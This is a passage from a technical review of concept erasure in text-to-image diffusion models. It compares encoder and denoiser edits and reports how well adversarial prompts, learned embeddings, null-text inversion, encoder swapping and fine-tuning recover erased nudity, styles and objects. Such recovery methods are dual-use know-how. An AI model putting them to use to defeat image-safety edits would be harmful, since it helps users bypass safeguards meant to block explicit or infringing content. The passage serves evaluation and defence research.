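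The two AdvUnlearn rows make a fairer comparison of locations because their image quality is nearly the same, with FIDs only about half a point apart. Editing the encoder instead of the U-Net cut successful attacks by two thirds. But it also made pictures follow their prompts less closely than the unedited model's do, which FID doesn't measure. The CLIP Score on everyday captions fell from 0.311 for the unedited model to 0.290 for AdvUnlearn on the encoder, compared with 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 improved AdvUnlearn's CLIP Score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also raised the attack success rate from 13 to 37 percent, so a developer can adjust $\gamma$ to choose almost any balance between the two within those ranges.

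The choice of attack also favours the encoder, because every prompt that UnlearnDiffAtk finds has to pass through the edited layers. The table therefore shows that the encoder is a good place to stop prompts, but it doesn't cover attacks that bypass the encoder.

AdvUnlearn's advantage over other methods was even larger for styles and objects. When Van Gogh's style was erased, 2 percent of attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn, compared with 36 percent against ESD and 96 percent against UCE. AdvUnlearn's FID was close to the original model's. For churches, 6 percent of attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn and 60 percent against ESD. ScissorHands, which resets and retrains the denoiser's most sensitive weights, also reached 6 percent, but its FID was 68.02.

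### How many encoder layers have to change

For nudity, resistance to the attack grew as AdvUnlearn edited more of the encoder's layers, and editing only the first few gave too little protection. For objects and styles, editing only the first layer was enough. This second result fits the causal tracing, which used only concrete attributes of that kind, but the nudity result is harder to reconcile with it.

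*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* suggests that nudity is a more abstract concept that often emerges from several cues in the prompt combined. If so, no single token conveys it, and the early layers have not yet combined the cues. Yet the paper's method, HiRM, changes only the first block and resists attacks about as well as AdvUnlearn. The number of layers that must change evidently also depends on the training objective.

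### HiRM: change the first block, aim at the last

Diff-QuickFix changes the first layer and also defines success there, by prescribing what that layer should output. HiRM changes the first block but defines success at the end of the encoder. Let $h_t$ be the last block's representation at position $t$, out of $T$ positions. For a prompt that names the target, HiRM minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-s\,r_t\rVert_2^2$$

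where $r_t$ is the direction in which to push the representation and $s$ sets its length. Only the first block's weights can change. Training traces the error back through the eleven frozen blocks and adjusts the first one until the final representation of "Van Gogh" lands near its new destination.

In the variant HiRM-R, each $r_t$ is a random direction. In HiRM-S, $r_t$ is the representation of a substitute, such as "painting", at the same position. If a concept has no obvious substitute, HiRM-S estimates a direction for the concept by comparing prompts with and without it, and sets $r_t$ to the prompt's own representation minus that direction.

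HiRM targets the last block's output because of what happened in an experiment that pushed the first block's output towards random vectors instead. On 931 test prompts, the erased concept appeared in 0.75 percent of images, compared with 7.09 percent for Diff-QuickFix, but the CLIP Score on everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. Early representations contain features that many concepts share, so scrambling them for one concept damages the others. With the last block as the target, the concept appeared in 2.47 percent of images and the CLIP Score recovered to 0.301.

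Neuron activity in the edited encoder supports the claim that the change is selective. The researchers listed the 50 most active neurons for each of 51 styles before and after erasing Van Gogh. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the before and after lists for Van Gogh's style was 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last. The overlap stayed high for the other styles.

With ordinary prompts, HiRM and Diff-QuickFix perform almost equally well. The HiRM paper tests them on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 51 styles with 20 kinds of object. HiRM-S suppressed the requested style in 96.2 percent of images and Diff-QuickFix in 96.4 percent. Accuracy on other styles was 92.7 percent for HiRM-S and 93.9 percent for Diff-QuickFix. For objects, HiRM-S was slightly better than Diff-QuickFix at erasing and slightly worse at preserving other content.

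HiRM resists adversarial prompts better than Diff-QuickFix. With nudity erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against Diff-QuickFix in 53.52 percent of cases, against HiRM-R in 22.54 percent and against HiRM-S in 19.01 percent. On 1,000 ready-made prompts from another attack, the rates were 21.2, 8.0 and 3.3 percent. Image quality did not suffer, since both HiRM variants have higher CLIP Scores than Diff-QuickFix and similar FIDs. HiRM is probably more robust because it trains the final output at every position, which the denoiser takes as input, while Diff-QuickFix corrects one token's path through one matrix.

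The attack success rates of 19.01 percent for HiRM-S and 21.13 percent for AdvUnlearn come from different tests, so their closeness doesn't show that the two methods are equally robust. The same attack succeeded against unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 78.17 percent of cases in the HiRM paper and 100 percent in the AdvUnlearn paper.

The HiRM paper also tries two attacks from Lu and colleagues on ten objects and three art styles. In the first, the original model begins a picture and the erased model finishes it. HiRM-S completed a recognisable object in 9.4 percent of cases, compared with 42.7 percent for UCE. The second attack adds noise partway through generation, and the rates were 7.0 percent for HiRM-S and 21.9 percent for UCE. HiRM-S's accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1 percent, the highest of the eight methods tested.

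This is a surprisingly good result for a method that leaves the denoiser unchanged. In these tests, the edited encoder still processes the prompt, and the changed encoding can evidently steer a half-finished image away from the target concept. The protection would fail if a user found conditioning vectors that still represented the target.

### TEA: making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

*TEA*, first posted in August 2026, also trains the encoder against an opponent, but uses a small classifier instead of an attack on the image model. A language model wrote prompts containing the target and, for each, five anchor prompts that describe a similar scene without it. For an artist's style, 20 such prompts were enough. The classifier, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the encoder's output, one token at a time. The encoder learns to make the classifier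 fail, while a second loss keeps the anchor prompts' vectors close to the original ones.

The method comes with a bound on how often the concept can return. The denoiser is frozen, so the chance that it draws the concept depends only on the conditioning vectors $c$. Call this chance $h(c)$. Let $R_{\text{target}}$ be its average over prompts that contain the target and $R_{\text{anchor}}$ its average over anchor prompts. Then

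$$R_{\text{target}}\le R_{\text{anchor}}+g$$

where $g$ is the largest gap that any classifier from a chosen family can find between the shares of the two kinds of prompt that it flags. The proof is short. One possible classifier flags every vector for which $h(c)$ exceeds some threshold, and its gap is at most $g$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 turns those shares into the averages of $h$, so these also differ by at most $g$. If no classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt, the concept appears as rarely for one as for the other.

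The guarantee covers only prompts that resemble the ones the researchers wrote, and an adversarial prompt or a learned embedding need not resemble them. It also requires the family of classifiers to include one that can predict what the denoiser will draw, but TEA trains against a two-layer network that takes single tokens as input. The denoiser may still be able to distinguish prompts that this small network cannot.

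TEA withstands adversarial prompts about as well as AdvUnlearn and trains much faster. Across three sets of ready-made prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average attack success rate was 1.14 percent for TEA and 1.38 percent for AdvUnlearn. TEA also had the better CLIP Score, at 30.72 compared with 29.17 for AdvUnlearn and 31.45 for the unedited model. Training took about 5 seconds for TEA and about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

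An encoder edit has to cover more than the concept's name, as one of TEA's control experiments shows. When the researchers trained only on the tokens that express the concept, success on one of the three prompt sets rose from 1.2 to 28.3 percent. The positions around the name also carry information about the concept, which may partly explain Diff-QuickFix's weakness too.

*TEA* also compares erasure locations, but with ten celebrities as the erased concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the three encoder edits in 4 to 6 percent of 50 attempts. Against three methods that act in the denoiser, it succeeded in 38 percent (GLoCE, which adds gated corrections), 76 percent (UCE) and 92 percent (ESD). These results agree with AdvUnlearn's table and have the same limitation, because the attack again consists of prompts.

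### Learned embeddings against an edited encoder

For AdvUnlearn's edited encoder, the gap between prompt searches and learned embeddings is wide on every target that the AdvUnlearn paper tested.

| Erased concept | Prompt search (UnlearnDiffAtk) | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |
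| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |

The four objects average 38 percent. Pham and colleagues recovered objects in 40 to 60 percent of images from the weight edits they tested, though with other prompts and a longer list of objects. The encoder edit may therefore give some protection, but much less than the prompt searches suggest. A developer who tested only prompts would have estimated the risk for Van Gogh at 2 percent.

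The function $h$ from TEA's bound helps explain the difference. An encoder edit leaves $h$ unchanged, so the same conditioning vectors still produce a church, and the edit can only make them harder to reach. It can stop most prompts made of real tokens from reaching them, but textual inversion searches a much larger set of inputs and adapts to the edit.

AdvUnlearn is vulnerable to textual inversion even though its own training uses freely adjustable vectors. Those vectors are placed in front of the concept's name and come from a short search that restarts each round. Textual inversion replaces the name altogether, searches for longer and is guided by real pictures. The training attacks probably never produced vectors close to the very long ones that textual inversion tends to find.

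An evaluation from 2026 reports a success rate of 76.76 percent for learned embeddings against AdvUnlearn's nudity edit, instead of 39.44 percent. The two tests probably used the same prompts, because both percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 142 (109 and 56), and the HiRM paper also uses 142 prompts for this concept. The gap of 53 images is unlikely to be due to chance.

The strength of the search is one possible cause. Textual inversion has no standard number of steps or set of example pictures, and AdvUnlearn's appendix gives settings for its prompt attack but not for the inversion. A longer search or better pictures would produce better embeddings.

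Results also depend on the detector. The HiRM paper counts an image when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.45, while *TEA* mostly uses 0.6. Switching detectors can matter even more. On one set of images from Flux, a newer image generator, the usual detector flagged 67.9 percent, while a vision-language model flagged 11.5 percent.

Two tests of the same method may also use different edited weights. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against UCE in 79.58 percent of cases in the AdvUnlearn paper and in 35.21 percent in the HiRM paper, where the researchers gave every method the same list of related terms to erase. Discrepancies this large are evidently not unusual in this field.

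The published details don't show which cause matters most. The higher figure is safer for a developer to plan with, because a weak search makes any defence look strong. The detector in the 2026 evaluation doesn't seem to flag everything, since under the same attack it found the concept in only 2.82 percent of images for SalUn and 16.90 percent for STEREO. Both methods edit the denoiser. SalUn retrains the U-Net weights that respond most to the concept, and STEREO searches for strong attacks before fine-tuning against them.

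These two results show that a denoiser edit can resist learned embeddings far better than AdvUnlearn does. Not all denoiser edits do, because inversion worked well on ESD and UCE, which also act in the denoiser. A denoiser edit can change $h$, but whether it does depends on the training.

The more resistant edits also make the model worse at generating other images. In the AdvUnlearn paper, SalUn's FID for the nudity edit is 33.62, twice that of the unedited model. In the HiRM paper, STEREO's accuracy on unrelated objects and styles is 52.8 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for HiRM-S. SalUn isn't consistently robust either. Prompt searches recovered churches from it in 62 percent of cases and parachutes in 74 percent.

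Neither the HiRM paper nor *TEA* reports a test with learned embeddings, so their low attack success rates apply only to prompts. HiRM changes only the first of the twelve blocks, so an optimiser may just need to find an input that this block turns into something the other eleven still encode as the erased concept. Until someone runs the test, there is no basis for assuming that either method does better than AdvUnlearn against learned embeddings.

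### Moving an edited encoder to another model, or taking it out

AdvUnlearn put the text encoder edited for Stable Diffusion 1.4 into three other models, without further training, to measure how well it worked there.

| Model | Attack success rate, original encoder | Attack success rate, edited encoder | FID, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 and 19.27 |
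| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 and 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 and 27.40 |

The transfer works almost perfectly on version 1.5, whose denoiser is very close to version 1.4's. It is much weaker on Protogen and DreamShaper, two community models that differ more from version 1.4. A denoiser trained differently may draw the concept from conditioning vectors that produced harmless images in version 1.4, and the edit did not account for those vectors.

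HiRM's encoder also works with U-Nets that carry LoRA weights, the small add-ons that hobbyists use to customise a model. In the sample pictures, an encoder with "dog" erased removed the dog from a park scene but kept the trees, and did not affect cats or lakes. UCE and MACE, which edit the U-Net, changed unrelated parts of the pictures in the same test. HiRM's encoder also transfers to Flux.

Newer models often have several text encoders, and the concept can enter through any of them. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, *TEA* trained all three, which lowered the average attack success rate from 42.79 to 7.49 percent. Two of the three can also be used in Flux, where they lowered the average from 66.24 to 24.51 percent without any training on Flux.

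Removing an edited encoder is just as easy. A user of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can download the stock version of CLIP and put it back. This restores the original model exactly, without example pictures, search or training. Basu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning the edited encoder on Van Gogh's paintings and their captions could also bring his style back. *TEA*'s threat model excludes attackers who change the weights.

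This hardly matters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the complete unedited model is public too. It matters for a developer who releases a new model only in erased form. Users can replace an edited stock encoder with the public original, but they have no clean copy of the new denoiser, or of the encoder if the developer trained a new one with it. On a hosted service, users can't replace any component, and an edited encoder can be a strong defence as long as the service accepts only text.

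## Erased Stable Diffusion: editing inside or outside cross-attention

An edit inside the denoiser is harder to remove than an edited text encoder, but the developer has to choose which of the denoiser's layers to train. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) allows a close comparison of these choices because its two variants use the same training loss. ESD-x trains only the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the other layers.

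### From a target distribution to a training loss

Gandikota and colleagues start from how often the edited model should draw each image. They want

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's probability of drawing image $x$, $P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two images used to be equally common, and one is ten times as likely as the other to show the concept. With $\eta=1$, that image becomes ten times rarer than the other.

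A diffusion model can't compute these probabilities directly, but it can estimate the gradient of their logarithm, which is the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Taking logarithms and gradients on both sides gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)-\eta\,\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, $P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)=P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)P(c)/P_{\theta_0}(x)$. The factor $P(c)$ doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient is zero, and

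$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)\right]$$

For a noisy image at a given timestep, each of these gradients is a noise prediction multiplied by the same negative constant. The constant cancels, so noise predictions can replace the gradients. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is then

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\left(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_\varnothing)\right]\right)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

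Training needs only the concept's name. At each step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised picture from that name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in this picture twice, once with the name and once with the null text, and the edited model learns to predict the combination of the two given in the loss. ESD only moves the model's predictions away from the target concept, whereas Ablating Concepts moves them towards an anchor such as "painting".

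The expression that the model learns is the classifier-free guidance rule with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. Users normally apply guidance as well. If the null-text prediction hasn't changed and the training has worked perfectly, the sampler's guided prediction becomes

$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_\varnothing)-\alpha\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_\varnothing)\right]$$

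With $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=7.5$, a prompt for Van Gogh steers the image away from his style as strongly as it steered the image towards that style before the erasure.

The derivation begins with $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of drawing an image when there is no prompt, but the loss trains only $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, the prediction for a prompt that names the concept. No term in the loss requires the null-text prediction to change, so a model could minimise the loss perfectly and still draw the concept as often as before when given no prompt.

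### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues expected the choice of layers to determine how much an edit depends on the prompt. In their Van Gogh test, ESD-x removed his style when the prompt named him and had little effect on other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures in other painters' styles. They recommend ESD-x for art styles, where a developer usually wants to leave similar artists' styles intact. They recommend ESD-u for objects and for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

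Gandikota and colleagues also said the edited weights were safe to release because even a user who had them couldn't get round the erasure. Pham and colleagues disproved this later the same year, using learned embeddings.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the advice on nudity. Its training objective, also applied only to cross-attention, removed much more nudity than ESD-x did. The paper suggests that ESD-x's weakness comes from using negative guidance as the training target, since other methods based on negative guidance also struggled with nudity. If so, the training objective explains some of the apparent effect of location.

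### The same loss in different layers

Lu and colleagues tested both ESD variants alongside five other methods, erasing ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried to recover each concept with learned embeddings and with UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search that the AdvUnlearn and HiRM papers also used. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives accuracy on concepts the edit should not have affected.

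| Method | Prompted by name | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

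Learned embeddings recovered the concept about half as often from ESD-u as from ESD-x. The gap is 34 percentage points, and the standard deviations across runs are about three points. The two variants score almost the same on unrelated concepts, so ESD-u resists recovery better without damaging those concepts more. The three methods that edit only cross-attention (UCE, ESD-x and RECE) have the three highest recovery rates.

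The variants differ much less under adversarial prompts, at 21.0 and 16.6 percent. UnlearnDiffAtk usually leaves the concept's name in the prompt, so the edited cross-attention layers can still respond to it. A learned embedding replaces the name and may bypass the edits in those layers, but the image still passes through the layers that ESD-u changed.

Lu and colleagues trained ESD-u and ESD-x for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, but ESD-u trains many more weights. ESD-u might therefore resist bypassing better because it can change the network more, regardless of what the layers do. A fairer test would train the same number of weights in each place, which would be hard because cross-attention is only a small part of the U-Net.

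Pham and colleagues' results also make the advantage of ESD-u less certain. In their test, learned embeddings recovered objects about equally often from UCE and from ESD trained outside cross-attention, whereas Lu and colleagues found a difference of almost 40 points between UCE and ESD-u. The length of the ESD training doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. Lu and colleagues trained for 200 steps at twice the original learning rate, instead of the original 1,000 steps, and this should if anything have made the edit weaker. The two groups may have run inversion differently. Lu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about the location of the edit because only they tested both variants of ESD, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

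### Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO

The bottom three methods in the table resist learned embeddings far better than ESD-u does, and they differ from it mainly in what they train the denoiser to do.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Lu and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each target with the original model, then changed the weights to increase the denoiser's error on those pictures. In other words, they minimised

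$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

ESD's loss reaches its minimum, zero, when the prediction matches its target. The loss Lu and colleagues used has no minimum, because it falls as the error grows and the error can always grow. Training for too long will ruin the model, as Kumari and colleagues found with a similar objective. Lu and colleagues stopped after 60 steps for most concepts and after only ten for English springers and garbage trucks.

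The task vector edit from Pham and colleagues subtracts a fine-tuning change from the original weights. If the fine-tuned weights are $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, the edited weights are

$$\theta'=\theta_0-\lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0)$$

Lu and colleagues used $\lambda=1.75$, so they moved the weights 1.75 times as far as fine-tuning had, in the opposite direction. This method has a fixed end point, but the subtracted change is not guaranteed to affect only the target.

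STEREO, like AdvUnlearn, fine-tunes against adversarial prompts that it has searched for, but it edits the denoiser instead of the encoder.

Changing the objective therefore matters about as much as changing the location. Moving ESD's loss out of cross-attention lowered recovery from 65.9 to 31.8 percent, and switching to one of these three methods lowered it to between 0.6 and 6.3 percent. The three methods also lowered accuracy on unrelated concepts (last column), from above 70 percent to between 52 and 60 percent. In the sample pictures where Van Gogh was erased, gradient ascent and STEREO also damaged churches and Picasso's style the most.

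General damage to the model can't account for all of the resistance. The gradient ascent model generated unrelated concepts correctly about half the time, but generated the target from a learned embedding in fewer than one image in a hundred. Still, a developer who needs a usable product may prefer ESD-u. No method in the table keeps accuracy on unrelated concepts above 70 percent while also keeping accuracy on the target with a learned embedding below 30 percent.

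### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two ways an erased model might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt directs generation, so the model steers away from the concept but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the probability that the model draws the concept when given no prompt. A prompt still guides the model towards the old target, but the model can no longer draw it well.

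ESD is derived from the goal of lowering $P_\theta(x)$ for every image of the concept, which would be destruction. But its loss trains only the model's response to the concept's name, which is closer to avoidance. Lu and colleagues accordingly place both ESD variants, along with UCE, on the avoidance side. ESD-u changes layers that affect every picture, but it doesn't necessarily lower the concept's probability in every picture.

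The two kinds of edit should differ in what the model draws instead of the erased concept. If the edit has destroyed the concept but left the guidance intact, the prompt should lead to the nearest thing the model can still draw, so the replacement should be much the same each time. If the edit has disrupted the guidance, the replacements should vary, as they do for a prompt of random letters.

To test this, Lu and colleagues applied each method at increasing strengths, prompted every edited model with the concept's name, and used CLIP to measure how far the pictures had moved from the original concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved away steadily and often converged on one alternative. With ESD-x and ESD-u, they moved quickly towards what the model draws without a prompt, then changed little as the edits got stronger. The replacements were also more varied than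 with gradient ascent and task vectors.

This supports the distinction between avoidance and destruction but doesn't establish it. Lu and colleagues accept that an avoidance method can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE does this, for example, when a developer tells it to redirect every Van Gogh prompt to "art". Some methods also fit neither category well. Task vectors and STEREO seem to destroy the concept when an attacker searches for inputs that recover it, but less so when the model is given part of a picture.

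### Part of a picture, or a noisier sampler

Most of Lu and colleagues' other tests keep the original prompt and change something on the image side. In the inpainting test, they cover the middle of a picture of the concept with a white square and have the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognises the concept in 61.7 to 69.1 percent of the completed pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7 percent for the unedited model.

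Those high figures mean little, because the square covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier is applied to the whole picture, where a church with a badly painted door still looks like a church. Lu and colleagues therefore also computed the CLIP Score inside the square alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE and ESD-x about 27, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. On this measure, ESD-u did better than gradient ascent, which scored 24.8. The task vector model, which completed *Starry Night*, scored 25.9.

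The HiRM paper adopted two more of these tests. In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. In the noise test, the sampler adds extra random noise after every step, so the image can move further from the path the edit would otherwise impose.

| Method | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise |
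|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vectors | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The five extra steps by the original model raise recovery by 17 points for ESD-x but by only 4 for ESD-u. This is consistent with which layers each method changes. Once a rough object is visible in the latent, self-attention and the convolutional layers can keep refining it. ESD-x leaves those layers unchanged, while ESD-u edits them, so starting from a rough object helps less with ESD-u. STEREO's rise from 3.2 to 21.2 percent suggests that its training against adversarial prompts covers the early steps, when the text most influences the layout, better than the later ones.

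Results in the completion test range from 3.2 to 62.1 percent after ten steps. Every model receives the same kind of unfinished picture, so the edited weights must account for at least part of that difference. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a model that pushes away from a concept could score as low as one that has lost it.

The noise test is weaker evidence than its figures imply, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures at different noise levels for each prompt and kept only the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. An ordinary sampler with a standard amount of randomness already produced the concept in 20.4 percent of images for ESD-x, 16.9 percent for UCE and 13.0 percent for ESD-u, well above the 1 to 4 percent in the main test, which prompted for the concept by name. A developer who checks an erasure with only one sampler could therefore miss failures that ordinary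 users will run into.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that random noise gives the concept a positive probability of returning. But the proof assumes that the model still responds weakly to the concept, which is what is in dispute. The probability may also be too small to matter.

The published version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, nudges the latent towards the concept at each step. Lu and colleagues report that this brought out traces of the concept in models that had withstood the other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it could supply some of the missing information.

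### Regenerating a concept under the null text

*TINA* uses a null-text attack, which searches for a starting noise from which the erased model regenerates a given picture of the concept with an empty prompt. The table compares this attack's success rates with those for learned embeddings in the same paper.

| Erased concept | Method | Part edited | Learned embedding | Null text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
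| Van Gogh | AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 44% | 70% |
| Van Gogh | ESD | Denoiser | 8% | 70% |
| Van Gogh | STEREO | Denoiser | 4% | 44% |
| Tench | ESD | Denoiser | 40% | 70% |
| Tench | SalUn | Denoiser | 58% | 72% |
| Tench | ScissorHands | Denoiser | 0% | 78% |
| Tench | STEREO | Denoiser | 2% | 72% |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| Nudity | SalUn | Denoiser | 2.82% | 71.13% |
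| Nudity | STEREO | Denoiser | 16.90% | 80.99% |

The AdvUnlearn results are unsurprising, because the method edits the text encoder, which can affect null-text generation only by changing the empty prompt's conditioning vectors, and developers have good reason to leave those alone. The results for SalUn, ScissorHands and STEREO are more surprising, because these methods change the denoiser and had reduced the success rate of learned-embedding attacks to a few percent on some of the same concepts.

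In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on ESD, UCE and Receler, the last of which trains against adversarial prompts. They erased ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the output with an object detector. When prompts named the category, the detector found it in 26.5 percent of images for ESD, 18.5 percent for UCE and 15.0 percent for Receler, compared with 96.1 percent for the unedited model. Adversarial prompts raised the rate to 66.7 percent for ESD and 36.9 percent for UCE, but Receler's was almost unchanged at 14.8 percent.

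The rate exceeded 90 percent for the methods without adversarial training when the starting noise was recovered from pictures of the category and the prompt was empty. Adding the category's name to the prompt made the category less likely to reappear. The supplement to *M-ErasureBench* (2026) reports rates above 50 percent for nearly every category with the empty prompt, but below 50 percent for a few, such as deer and horses, when the prompt included the name. This would be expected if the edits take effect mainly when the prompt names the concept.

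*M-ErasureBench* also covers attackers who don't have the erased model and must prepare their inputs on the public original. Starting noise prepared this way still brought back most categories more than half the time under the empty prompt, which suggests that the edits had only a small effect on null-text generation. Word embeddings learned on the original transferred less well, with rates below 50 percent for most categories. An embedding that fits the original model may resemble the concept's ordinary name closely enough for the edit to affect it too. Adding random noise to the example pictures first made the embeddings work more often, perhaps because it moved them further from the name.

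### Is this knowledge or reconstruction?

Null-text tests begin with a picture of the concept, so they may show only that the model can reproduce a picture it was given. This objection also applies to learned embeddings, but it is much stronger for null-text tests. The starting noise holds 16,384 numbers, compared with 768 in a learned embedding. That is as many as the latent of the finished picture, so the noise has room to encode the whole image. The sampler in these tests is also deterministic and nearly reversible, so running it backwards from almost any picture should produce starting noise that regenerates the picture.

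People can edit a photograph by running it backwards through the model, changing the prompt, and running the model forwards again. This works even on photographs the model has never seen, so regenerating a picture of a tench is weak evidence that an erased model retains the concept. The success rates in *TINA* also look suspiciously uniform. For tench, they stay between 68 and 78 percent for every method tested, while success rates with learned embeddings range from 0 to 58 percent. If the test measured what remained after each edit, the rates would probably vary more across such different methods. STEREO's 44 percent on Van Gogh is the main exception.

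*TINA* offers some internal evidence in reply. It collected 50 recovered noises for each of four objects erased with ESD, then recorded the activity each noise caused deep in the U-Net. The noises did not group by object, but the activity formed four clear clusters. This shows that the noise carries information about the object and that the U-Net can extract it. The clusters don't show where the information came from, because pictures of fish and churches might produce different activity even in a network that had learned neither.

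The follow-up paper from August 2026, *TINA+*, concedes that unconstrained inversion can make even a randomly initialised diffusion model, which has learned nothing, reproduce the target. *TINA* therefore went too far in concluding that its success "proves" that visual knowledge survives.

*TINA+* responds by rejecting routes that don't look like normal diffusion. During training, a noisy latent is a mixture of a clean latent $z_0$ and random noise. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the clean latent's variance that remains at step $t$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions, the expected squared length of the mixture is

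$$\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d$$

At the noisiest step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to zero, so the latent's squared length should be close to $d=16{,}384$. The false reconstructions pass through latents whose length falls far below the expected value. *TINA+* penalises paths through such latents and reports that the penalty suppresses reconstructions from random networks but still allows concepts to be recovered from erased models.

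This removes one kind of false positive, but a vector can have a normal length and still encode a picture. The same problem affects an earlier reply by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, who found starting noises that produced high-quality images of erased concepts and were about as likely as those for ordinary images. The probability density of standard random noise depends only on the vector's length:

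$$\log p(z)=-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

A normal likelihood on this measure therefore adds little to a check on length.

A random network is also a weak control because it has never learned edges, textures or shapes. An erased model keeps all of these and could use them to reconstruct a fish from the information in the noise. As with learned embeddings, a diffusion model trained on everything except the target would be a better control.

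Until someone runs that control for null-text inversion, the completion test is the better evidence that concepts survive, because the picture is still mostly noise after 5 of 50 steps and the erased model has to supply most of the detail. The completion test's results also differ greatly between methods, while *TINA*'s mostly don't.

Null-text inversion poses less practical risk than one would expect from its success rates, because someone who uses it to regenerate a picture must already have that picture and gets roughly the same one back. It matters more for image editing, where a user uploads a picture containing the concept and asks for a variation.

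Fine-tuning an erased model to see whether the concept returns raises a similar question, because the fine-tuning may teach the concept again. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) use very light fine-tuning, reasoning that a concept that returns after a small change was suppressed, not removed. A small change makes relearning less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Defences on the image side

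Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a defence that works during generation. It pauses at one denoising step and uses the cross-attention maps of an unedited model to find the part of the latent that matches the erased concept. It replaces that part with fresh noise, then lets the erased model continue. This reduced recovery by up to 40 percent in the hardest null-text setting. The improvement also suggests that much of the recovered concept came from the starting noise, since the erased model often failed to redraw the concept after that part of the latent was replaced. IRECE needs a copy of the unedited model and control of the sampler, so it suits a hosted service but doesn't protect weights that a developer has released.

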